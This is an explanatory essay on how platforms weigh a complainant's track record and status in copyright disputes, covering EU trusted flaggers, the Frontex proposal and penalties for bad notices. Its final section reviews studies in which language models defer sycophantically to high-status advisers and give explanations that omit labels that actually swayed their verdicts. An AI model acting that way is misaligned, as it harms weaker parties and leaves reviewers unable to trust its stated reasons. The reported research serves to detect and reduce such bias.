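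A single average also mixes different kinds of claim. On YouTube, some rights holders can claim a video by hand when the software has found no match. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of these manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. The higher dispute rate doesn't prove that manual claims are wrong more often, but if they are, an overall record would barely show it, because they make up under 0.5% of all claims. An overall record would also hide a label's mistakes about fair use. If the label is right in 99.5% of a million ownership claims and in 60% of a thousand claims where the uploader pleads fair use, its combined accuracy is still 99.46%.

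Judging a complainant's record within narrow categories takes many cases, which small complainants seldom have. A songwriter who was right in four of her five claims has an 80% record, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. A large company can show within weeks that it is reliable, while an equally careful songwriter may never file enough claims to do so. Some complainants have no history. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, describes a company founded in 2025 that claimed the copyright in a musician's five-year-old recording. A platform can spot the problem without a track record, because a company that did not exist when the recording was made would have had to acquire the rights from someone, and the platform can ask for the contract.

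Past deference can inflate a record too. Suppose 80% of a company's claims are valid, and the platform accepts all of those and half of the invalid ones. If the platform then counts every accepted claim as valid, the company's record is 90%. Because of this record, reviewers check less and accept 80% of its invalid claims, which raises the record to 96%. When they accept 95% of them, the record reaches 99%, even though still only 80% of the company's claims are valid.

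Random audits would break this loop. The platform would draw a random sample from all of a complainant's claims, including those it accepted and those nobody disputed, and give them to reviewers who can't see the sender's name. For a company that is right 98% of the time, a sample of 400 claims gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Audits work better for questions of ownership than for fair use, where careful reviewers will disagree.

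### Three positions on using the record

Whether a decision-maker should use a complainant's record is a separate question from whether the record is accurate. One view is that an adjudicator should use all the information that predicts the right answer, because ignoring some of it means making more mistakes. Suppose half of the respondents who face an invalid claim can produce a document that is weaker evidence than the licence, and so can 5% of those who face a valid claim. The results for 1,000 claims by each company are as follows.

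| | Document produced, claim valid | Document produced, claim invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 49 | 10 |
| Company B | 40 | 100 |

An adjudicator who doesn't know the records does best by siding with every respondent who has the document, and gets 89 cases wrong. One who knows the records sides with A and against B, and gets 50 wrong. The 39 errors avoided would have harmed companies with valid claims and the musicians they pay. But all ten people whom A wrongly accused now lose, although they would have won with the same document against B.

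The best argument for excluding status and track record from the merits is that those ten people had no control over what A did in other cases. The US Federal Rules of Evidence already exclude some evidence of this kind. A party generally can't use a person's character to prove how that person acted on a particular occasion, and can present a witness as a truthful person only after the other side has attacked the witness's truthfulness. But total exclusion would be hard to defend on a platform, because a fraudster who had sent 500 false notices would get a fresh start with the 501st. A workable version would let past abuse trigger identity checks and closer reading but keep it out of the final judgement.

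Others would scrutinise the stronger party more, which is reasonable if it means checking its claims more often, but not if it means doubting each claim more. A company that makes a million claims with a 1% error rate wrongs 10,000 people, while a songwriter who makes ten claims with a 30% error rate wrongs three. An hour spent examining the company's methods therefore protects far more people, and the company can answer questions more easily. Its errors may also be harder to see if its opponents are afraid to object. But a single claim from the company is still much more likely to be right than one from the songwriter, and discounting it because the company is large would be automatic sympathy for the weaker party.

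### Is a track record the right kind of evidence?

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over cases in which statistics support a verdict that seems unjust. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) discusses a case in which a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. Six of every ten taxis in town belong to the Red Cab company, so there is a 60% chance that the taxi was one of theirs. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet few people would make the company pay on this evidence alone. Thomson's explanation is that the company's share of the taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. A witness's report of seeing a red taxi is different, because the taxi's colour would help explain the report.

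A's 98% record can measure how reliable A is as a witness, even though its other claims have no causal connection with this respondent's licence. Whether it does depends on how A decides to complain. Suppose A's staff search its licensing files before every complaint. The complaint is then causally connected with the absence of a licence, and the 98% measures how well the search works. Now suppose A instead sends automatic notices about everything on sites where 98% of the music is pirated. It would have sent this notice whether or not the uploader had a licence. In that case the 98% is like the share of taxis, because it describes only the sites A chose, and A has no evidence about this respondent.

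David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher draw a similar distinction in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A belief based on the file search is sensitive, but one based on the mass notice is not. They think sensitivity matters to courts because of its effect on incentives. Valuing it for its own sake, they argue, would mean accepting more wrong verdicts to satisfy a philosophical definition of knowledge. If courts convict people on statistics about a group, obeying the law does little to protect any one member of it. Similarly, in copyright disputes, if A's record outweighs any licence the guitar teacher can produce, paying for a licence does little to protect her, and A will sell fewer licences.

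Frederick Schauer criticised the distinction between individual and statistical evidence in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that supposedly individual evidence also rests on generalisations, such as how often eyewitnesses are right. That is a good reason not to ban statistics from the process, but the file search still differs from the mass notice, and a platform can investigate that difference by asking how the complainant checks its claims. Even a careful search is evidence only against a defence it could have confirmed. Licensing files, for example, can show that the teacher had no permission, but not whether her lesson was fair use.

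### Credibility excess

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her identity. An adjudicator would commit it by discounting the guitar teacher's explanation on the assumption that amateurs don't understand copyright. Giving A exactly the credibility that a sound audit supports would not be testimonial injustice, because no prejudice is involved.

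Fricker was less troubled by credibility excess, where a speaker receives more belief than the evidence warrants. She argued that credibility isn't a scarce good like money, so giving one person too much needn't leave another with too little. José Medina disagreed in a 2011 article, arguing that people judge credibility by comparison, so an excess for some tends to come with a deficit for others. His example was the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury's excessive trust in white witnesses is connected to its refusal to believe the Black defendant. Emmalon Davis later argued that an excess can also wrong the person who receives it, for example when others treat a member of a minority as an expert on the whole group.

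Medina is right about disputes over a single fact, whether or not the same holds for conversation in general. If an adjudicator raises the probability that the complainant's claim is valid from 50% to 90%, the probability that the respondent is right falls to 10%. Giving one side an unearned advantage therefore harms the other side equally, even if the adjudicator thinks no ill of the respondent.

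These arguments favour a limited use of the record. A platform can reasonably use it to decide which claims to review first, how closely to check them, and what to do with claims that nobody contests. Once a respondent produces specific evidence, the platform should ask the complainant to answer it and shouldn't accept a good record in place of an answer. A bad record is different because the complainant, not the respondent, is responsible for it. A platform could therefore lower a claim's odds when the complainant has a poor record, but never raise them above the average for that type of claim because the record is good. If the average were 90%, A's claim in the licence example would come out at about 15% instead of 49.5%, and B's would stay at 7.4%. The platform would be wrong more often in A's cases, but it would be deciding them on the respondent's evidence. How probable a claim must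 be before the platform acts is a separate question about the standard of proof.

### Trusted flaggers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators award "trusted flagger" status to organisations that show expertise in a kind of illegal content, independence from platforms, and diligence, accuracy and objectivity. Platforms must handle notices within a flagger's area of expertise first and without undue delay. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that these notices should be more accurate than an average user's. It also says that platforms alone are responsible for deciding whether to remove anything, so on paper a flagger's reputation affects only how soon its notices are handled.

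*EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026. They include child-protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. Individuals can't hold the status, according to the *Trusted flaggers* page of the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to a Commission estimate cited by the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026).

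Platforms had similar arrangements before the DSA, and many continue. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a Commission study found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, and that their members were often chosen for their reputation. The DSA requires more than reputation, but regulators don't necessarily measure accuracy before they award the status. *What can we learn from "trusted flaggers" decisions?*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the German regulator was willing to infer diligence, accuracy and objectivity from expertise and competence. Italy's regulator designated Telefono Azzurro, a child-protection charity, while it was still developing a formal procedure for assessing content. The status therefore starts as a prediction that a flagger's reports will be accurate, which has to be tested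 against the reports it later submits.

Qualifying as a trusted flagger takes resources as well as skill. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organisation spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time on its application. Several had no budget for the work, which employees did on top of their other duties. Their success with platforms also varied widely. One interviewee who dealt with intellectual property reported a very high success rate and said such cases are more clear-cut than political content. Another described repeated refusals and complained to the regulator.

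Giving trusted flaggers priority evidently doesn't guarantee that platforms will agree with them, or even respond quickly. heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that AliExpress removed nothing in response to three reports in 2025 from vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, although one concerned a toy that is illegal to sell in the EU. Facebook took seven days to react to a seller who posed as a struggling animal sanctuary. These are the flagger's own accounts, and a refusal can be correct, but they are hard to reconcile with the fear that platforms obey every trusted notice.

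The Commission published draft guidelines on the system on 29 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year. The guidelines are not binding. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, the draft makes clear that a notice need not lead to removal and that priority must not replace the platform's independent assessment. EFF and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 want platforms to take particular care across borders, because a post that is illegal in one member state may be lawful in another.

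Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on their notices and what platforms did with them. The draft's template would add details of each notice, including the law it cited and whether the platform disputed the notice. Researchers could use these details to build a track record for each type of claim. They would still need audits, because a platform can accept a bad notice.

A flagger can also lose its status. If a platform finds that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must inform the regulator, which can suspend the flagger while it investigates. Under the draft, the flagger may respond before the regulator revokes its status. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, objects that the status lasts indefinitely unless revoked. It wants flaggers linked to governments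 to reapply every two years and meet minimum performance standards. Ireland has already set a time limit for its central bank, designating it for only three years.

#### The Frontex proposal

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed letting Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public social media posts and apply to become a trusted flagger. The Commission argues that smuggling networks adapt quickly and use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings. A specialised agency could find such posts sooner than ordinary users, and platforms would remain free to reject its notices. Public bodies can already hold the status, and Jahangir notes that financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal use it to report fraud. But no EU agency or law enforcement body has held it yet.

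Under the plan, Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over information about users. Gullo (2026) reports in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* that a coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the Commission to withdraw the plan. The coalition argues that platforms would treat a Frontex notice as if it were an order. The concern is greater because the plan covers disinformation as well as smuggling, and false statements are often lawful. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, quotes a member of the European Parliament who said the plan would put online speech "under a border agency's watch".

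The Commission's own draft guidelines count against the proposal. They advise regulators not to give the status to authorities that can issue removal orders, because a platform may not know in which capacity the authority is writing. Frontex could only request orders, so the advice, read literally, might not exclude it, but the reason behind the advice still applies. A platform that rejected a Frontex notice would know that the agency could then ask a national authority for an order, so it might find it easier to accept a doubtful notice. That pressure would come from the agency's powers, not from a record of accurate notices. Letting Frontex either send priority notices or request orders, but not both, would remove much of the conflict, though it would not settle whether a border agency should monitor lawful speech.

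### Penalties for bad complaints

A track record gives a complainant a reason to be accurate only if the complainant loses something when it makes errors. In the US, section 512(f) of the copyright statute penalizes knowing misrepresentation. The best-known case under it began in 2007, when Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that a rights holder must consider fair use before it sends a notice. But the court also held that a sincere belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the removal.

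Large companies pay for wrongful claims too rarely to make routine checking worthwhile. In one of the exceptions, the voting-machine maker Diebold agreed in 2004 to pay $125,000 after a court found that it had knowingly misused takedown notices against people who published its internal emails. Suppose a company spends $2 to check each claim, and 2% of its claims are wrong. Checking saves money only if the company expects each wrong claim to cost it more than $100. If one wronged respondent in 1,000 sues and wins, the average award has to exceed $100,000. A guitar teacher who lost a week's advertising income couldn't show damage on that scale, even though the statute also lets her recover legal fees.

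Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to act without the respondent having to go to court. If someone frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then suspend processing of their notices for a reasonable time. It has to consider the number of bad notices, their share of the total, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the sender's intention. The first two factors can conflict when the sender is large. A company with ten million notices, of which 0.1% are manifestly unfounded, has wronged up to 10,000 people but has a far better rate than an individual with one bad notice in five. The word "manifestly" also excludes most arguable mistakes about fair use. The platform must impose the suspension itself, possibly on a record company whose licences it needs.

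YouTube's practice suggests that the heaviest penalties fall on small senders. It closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, but its reviewers record almost no abuse through the Enterprise Webform. YouTube says that Content ID partners usually supply faulty reference files by mistake. It asks the partner to cut the faulty part, withdraw the file or request another review. If the partner doesn't reply, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. Removing the file corrects the error, and deliberate fraud does deserve a harsher response than a mistake, but the partner loses only income that it had no right to.

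If a sender had to pay the respondent a fixed amount for each claim that an independent reviewer found baseless, the sender's costs would grow with the number of people harmed. In the example above, a payment of a little over $100 would make checking worthwhile if reviewers caught every wrong claim, but it would have to be more than $1,000 if they caught one in ten. A payment that large might deter an honest songwriter from complaining, so a platform could waive it for a sender's first few mistakes.

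## How language models respond to a party's status

Even if a platform decides that a complainant's reputation should not affect the final judgement, a language model may still be influenced by the name on the complaint. Researchers have tested how models respond to many kinds of status cue, but most of these tests are quizzes or rating tasks without a complainant or respondent, so their results apply only partly to disputes.

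### Why a status cue can change a verdict

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In that text, official registries and established newspapers are often right, and writers tend to treat them as right even when they aren't. A model that predicts such text well will tend to do the same. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) take the view that models pick up people's ideas about credibility from the training data and have no preferences of their own.

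Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers. People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can strengthen a tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) treats deference to experts as one form of it. In a dispute system the user is normally the platform, not the record label, so this training helps the label only if the model also learns to agree with confident people quoted in the file.

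A model may also favor experts because it sensibly infers that they are more likely to be right. If it ignored a doctor's expertise when the doctor and a first-year student disagreed about a drug, it would make more mistakes. The inference is much weaker when the expert is a party to the dispute. A record label that has filed a complaint will maintain that the guitar lesson is unlawful whether it is or not, whereas an independent doctor would probably have given a different opinion if the facts had been different. Trusting experts can therefore improve a model's answers in a medical quiz but make it too deferential in a dispute.

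### Official sources, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, events and other things, so that no model could know the answer from its training. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for the same person, and the model had to choose between them. All 13 models have downloadable weights, and they range from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Four are from the Qwen2.5 family and three each are from OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

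Each model saw a pair first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. The researchers measured the source's effect as

P(A with sources) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer. If naming the sources raises this from 50% to 65%, the effect is 15 percentage points. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers also showed every pair in reverse order.

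Across the 13 models, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favor claims from newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

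Nothing in the tables showed which fact was true, but most of the models picked one even when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 gave that option a probability below 3% on the pairs without sources, and naming the sources changed this only slightly for most models. Courts, by contrast, have a rule for cases that the evidence leaves open.

Repeating a claim could outweigh the source's status. When the researchers showed a government table once and a conflicting table from a single social media user twice, all the models favoured the user's version. The average shift was 30 percentage points, although the second copy contained nothing new. The shift was only about 6 points when two different users supported the same claim in a single table, so the models were responding much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. A company whose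 claim appears in a complaint form, a lawyer's letter and a witness statement might benefit in the same way, though nobody has tested this with long documents.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to answer a repeated claim as the original model had answered when the claim appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The method is designed to keep the model's preference for official sources, and in the comparison between government and social media that preference grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points. A dispute system using this method would therefore be less swayed by repeated claims but would still defer to official sources.

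Some of the preference for official sources is reasonable. If a civil registry gives one birth date and an anonymous account gives another, and nothing else is known, the registry is more likely to be right. But a dispute usually contains other evidence, and the institution often has something to gain. The experiment included neither other evidence nor an institution with something to gain, and the models answered without reasoning step by step.

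### How an adviser's rank affects wrong answers

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested rank more finely in *Who Endorsed It?*. They took multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine and added one line stating which answer a person thought was correct. In the law questions, this person was an undergraduate law student, a third-year law student, a law clerk or a senior legal counsel. The line gave no reasons, and the person was right in some versions and wrong in others.

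Gemma 3 12B answered 46% of the law questions correctly on its own. It scored 98% when a senior counsel endorsed the right answer and about 6% when she endorsed a wrong one, so it was mostly repeating her opinion. A wrong answer from an undergraduate lowered its score by only 15 points. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern in one set of medical questions. A wrong answer from a first-year student lowered its 54% score by 2 points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. The model's confidence also rose when the physician misled it.

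The other models were Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Phi-4-Reasoning, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Rank had an influence across the set, but not every figure fits this pattern. Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher on algebra with a wrong hint than with none, which suggests that its score without a hint understated its ability, though the gain shrank as the adviser's rank rose. The researchers also read the answers directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the results for the four reasoning models don't show what those models would have answered after working through the question.

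This deference can improve a model's answers. At Gemma 3 12B's rates, the senior counsel's endorsement would raise accuracy on the law questions if she was right more than about 43% of the time, assuming she was equally reliable on easy and hard questions. A neutral legal expert would easily exceed that rate. In a dispute, however, each side's lawyer endorses her own client's case. If the record label has a senior counsel and the guitar teacher has no lawyer, the model receives only her endorsement, which would be the same if the label were wrong.

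Joswin and colleagues looked inside three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to find where a wrong hint changes the answer. They used medical questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint. With a wrong hint from a physician, Llama got 15% of these right, Qwen 29% and Gemma 34%. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which answer was leading after each one. The correct answer led through most of the layers, until the physician's answer overtook it at layer 17 in Llama, 29 in Qwen and 28 in Gemma. Hints from lower-ranked people had much less effect.

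The researchers conclude that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained small classifiers to identify the correct option letter from the model's internal activity when there was no hint. In cases where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But in the training cases, the correct letter was also the one the model was about to choose. The classifiers may have learned to detect the model's choice, in which case the drop shows only that the hint changed that choice.

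Written reasoning did not reliably prevent the error. In one example, Gemma correctly worked out the body chemistry of a patient with untreated diabetes, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted that reasoning. A dispute system could similarly set out the law on fair use correctly and then uphold the label's complaint anyway. A reviewer should therefore check that the result follows from the reasons, even if the reasons are sound.

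*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of AI agents spend 12 turns discussing which of two texts was better, with one agent playing a member of the public and the other an authority. In tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, experts, leaders and mentors had more influence than people with a formal office, such as judges. The authorities prevailed mainly because they held their position while the member of the public was flexible, and they had no such influence when they were neutral. This may be relevant to disputes because parties to a dispute also rarely concede, although deciding a dispute is very different from judging writing.

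### Reconsidering a decision after an expert objects

In many disputes, the losing side objects to the first decision and the system reviews it. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested a similar step. They had a model answer a yes-or-no question about a short text, then told it that another AI assistant disagreed and let it change its answer. In one version the assistant was anonymous, and in another it was a specialist in the field. The main test used 1,989 questions on medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts.

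The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. All five became less accurate after a specialist disagreed, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. Reconsidering helps only if a model corrects enough errors to make up for the right answers it abandons. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. The change in accuracy is

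(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*,

so accuracy rises only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts with 90% of its answers right has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

In a further test, the assistant also gave a short argument. GPT-4o-mini then changed a larger share of its wrong answers (70.0%) than of its right ones (27.7%). But 91.8% of its first answers were right, so for every 1,000 questions it corrected 57 errors and made 254 new ones.

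This setup exaggerates the harm that a real expert would do. The assistant always contradicted the model's first answer, so it was right only about 8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. People who challenge a real decision probably have a good case more often than that. The comparison between the specialist and the anonymous assistant avoids this problem because both disagreed with the same answers.

In that comparison, the specialist label had mixed effects. When the other party gave no argument, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers if that party was a specialist and 10.0% if it was an anonymous assistant. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers slightly less often for the specialist and became more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answers more often for the specialist overall, but the increase came entirely from the contract questions, which are the closest to a legal dispute.

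In the cleanest test, the specialist and the anonymous assistant gave the same argument. The specialist label alone made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. Tang and Lin also ran this test on four newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini-3.6-Flash, GPT-5.6-terra and Grok-4.5, and found a smaller average effect of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). GPT-5.6-terra was more susceptible to the label when the assistant gave no argument, changing its answer 6.8 points more often for a specialist. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer in that test.

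The models also responded to what the prompt claimed about the specialist's reliability. GPT-5.6-terra changed 9.2% of its answers when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, 13.6% when it added nothing, and 15.2% when it mentioned a good track record. A model should respond to a measured track record, but a complainant could simply claim a good one in its complaint. A dispute system should therefore supply the record itself and disregard the parties' descriptions of their own reliability.

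Telling three models to change an answer only if the text supported the change cut the number of right answers they abandoned from 171 to 76 in total when the assistant gave no argument. The instruction worked less well when the assistant gave an argument, and it made no significant difference for the four newer models. In all these tests, the specialist was another AI assistant with no interest in the outcome, so the tests measure the influence of expertise rather than that of a powerful party.

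### Labels that change a verdict without appearing in the reasons

Telling a model who wrote a text can change how it rates the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 political and social topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and others attributed the statement to a person of a given nationality or to an AI model.

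Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. It fell for all four models when statements were attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points overall and about 24 points on international relations. In one case, it gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person", but 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that someone from China should not hold that view. Similarly, a model could discount a sophisticated legal argument from a guitar teacher because it seems unlikely to come from her.

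The study measured how much models agreed with opinions, which have no correct rating, and didn't compare companies with individuals. It is still relevant to platforms because the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports the researchers' concern about models that moderate content and suggests running each evaluation with and without the source named. A difference between the results would show that naming the source influenced the model, even if the model never mentioned it.

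In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found that models often don't mention a label's influence when they explain their choices. They asked six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text, for example by describing its author as "educated" or "uneducated", and then swapped the labels. The table gives the results for the education labels on the story pairs.

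| Model | Increase in choosing the first story when its author was the educated one (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned education |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5% |

Expert status had a similar effect. GPT-4o was 18 points more likely to choose the first answer to a factual question when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the second as an unknown author's than when the labels were reversed. Its explanations never mentioned the expert. Gender labels had little effect on any model.

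Labels also appeared in explanations when they had little effect on the choice. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen3 235B's explanations included the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed its decisions. An auditor who searched the explanations for bias would therefore have raised a false alarm about ethnicity and missed most of the effect of education on choices between stories. The prompt called only for a brief account of why one text was better, so fuller explanations might have included the labels more often.

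The format is fairly close to adjudication, since the model had to choose between two sides and give reasons, but a story contest has no rules, no burden of proof and nobody who loses money. Other research also finds that models used as judges are easily influenced. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including one towards authority, and reports that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

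### People judging merchants and customers

Research on real disputes is much scarcer. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 conflicts from Dianping, a Chinese site where customers review local businesses. In each, a customer had posted a complaint and the merchant had replied. The researchers added material to one side's statement, such as a reference to the platform's rules, a threat or an offer of compensation, while keeping the core facts the same. Fifty people then judged which side was more reasonable. Half worked alone, and the other half saw a suggestion that the researchers described as coming from an AI.

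People who worked alone were more likely to support the merchant when a statement was changed to refer to rules, make threats, offer or request compensation, use technical language or run longer. This could happen even when the customer's statement was the one changed. With compensation, for instance, the share of "support the merchant" verdicts rose by 15.5 percentage points. One participant took a merchant's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, while another thought a customer's request for a discount was unreasonable.

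The results for threats and compensation are the most reliable. The researchers tested ten kinds of addition, and the other three effects would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Not all the merchants were powerful institutions; one was a newly opened bakery that had limited how many customers could enter at once.

With the suggestions, four of the five biases weakened, and the one towards technical language was no longer statistically significant. The bias towards the merchant when someone cited the rules became stronger. A new bias appeared when one side cited an outside source, although the researchers had inserted only an empty web link. One participant assumed that the AI had already verified it.

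These results don't measure a model's own bias, because no model wrote the suggestions. The researchers prepared them from the votes and reasons of Dianping users who had judged the original conflicts. The suggested verdict stayed the same whatever the researchers added to the file, so a threat or an offer could not change it, though either might have swayed a real model. The other group saw no suggestions, so the study also can't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of labeling it as AI advice. It does show that an even-handed suggestion can reduce human bias without removing it, which matters wherever a person reviews a model's draft, as in the AAA's arbitration system.

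Some evidence suggests that models lean towards the customer. *CyberJurors* (2026) tested models on e-commerce disputes and found them substantially less accurate when the seller had won than when the buyer had. The gap was widest when the point in dispute was ambiguous. This could reflect automatic sympathy for buyers, but the benchmark measures accuracy against human jurors' verdicts. If those jurors leaned towards sellers, as Li and colleagues' participants sometimes did, a neutral model would also appear to favour buyers. The disputes that sellers won may also have been harder to judge.

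### Companies, sympathetic defendants and precedent

A large company can also do worse because of its name. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models an employment-discrimination case in which the employer was either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. The models decided whether the company had discriminated and how much it should pay. All five awarded more on average against the prestigious company.

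| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9 million | $21.8 million | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5 million | $24.8 million | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5 million | $17.2 million | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9 million | $25.1 million | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3 million | $74.5 million | 3.1 |

Liu ran each version only ten times per model, and the awards varied widely, with Gemini's ranging from $20 million to $325 million. The difference may also not be bias, since a model could reasonably assume that a prestigious firm pays higher salaries, so that its employees lost more, or that it takes a larger award to deter a richer company. The case file would have to state the salaries and the company's income to rule out these explanations. The study compares two employers, so it can't show whether a model favours employees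 over companies.

In one careful legal experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced human judges but not a language model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case paired a more or less sympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it.

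The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran could not make it behave like the judges by changing its instructions. A later paper, also titled *Judge AI* (2026), again describes the models as more formalistic than the judges, meaning they follow legal rules more closely. It adds that sympathy had no legal relevance in this case, so the model was right to ignore it.

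Of the model experiments, this one is the closest to real adjudication, but it tested sympathy rather than institutional power. The parties in a war crimes case are also very different from a record label and a guitar teacher. In addition, the precedent gave GPT-4o something definite to follow. It had favoured experts in Marioriyad and colleagues' comparison, where it had only a general instruction to judge correctness and clarity.

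Labels probably matter most when a model is unsure. In Marioriyad and colleagues' tests, they influenced choices between stories, where quality is a matter of taste, more than choices between factual answers. Tang and Lin found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B tended to have a weaker preference between yes and no when they changed an answer than when they kept it. Mammen and colleagues' models were especially easy to sway on algebra, even though it has definite answers, but they answered only about 18% to 36% of the algebra questions correctly without a hint, so they were unsure too. If this explanation is right, a record label's name would do little harm in a dispute over who owns a recording, where documents can settle the matter, and more in a dispute over fair use.

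A model may also have to decide a case that involves its own developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. But when it tested models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as judges, it found no significant bias towards the judge's own company for any of the seven. The judges were scoring other models' answers rather than deciding claims against their developers.

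No published experiment appears to give a model the same dispute twice, with the company and the individual switching roles. The JudiFair benchmark changes details about the parties in court cases but does not swap the two sides. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest models they include are the four that Tang and Lin tested, on questions with no parties. It is therefore unknown whether a current model would treat the record label's complaint differently if the guitar teacher had made it against the label.

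## Advantages of large parties that remain when names are hidden

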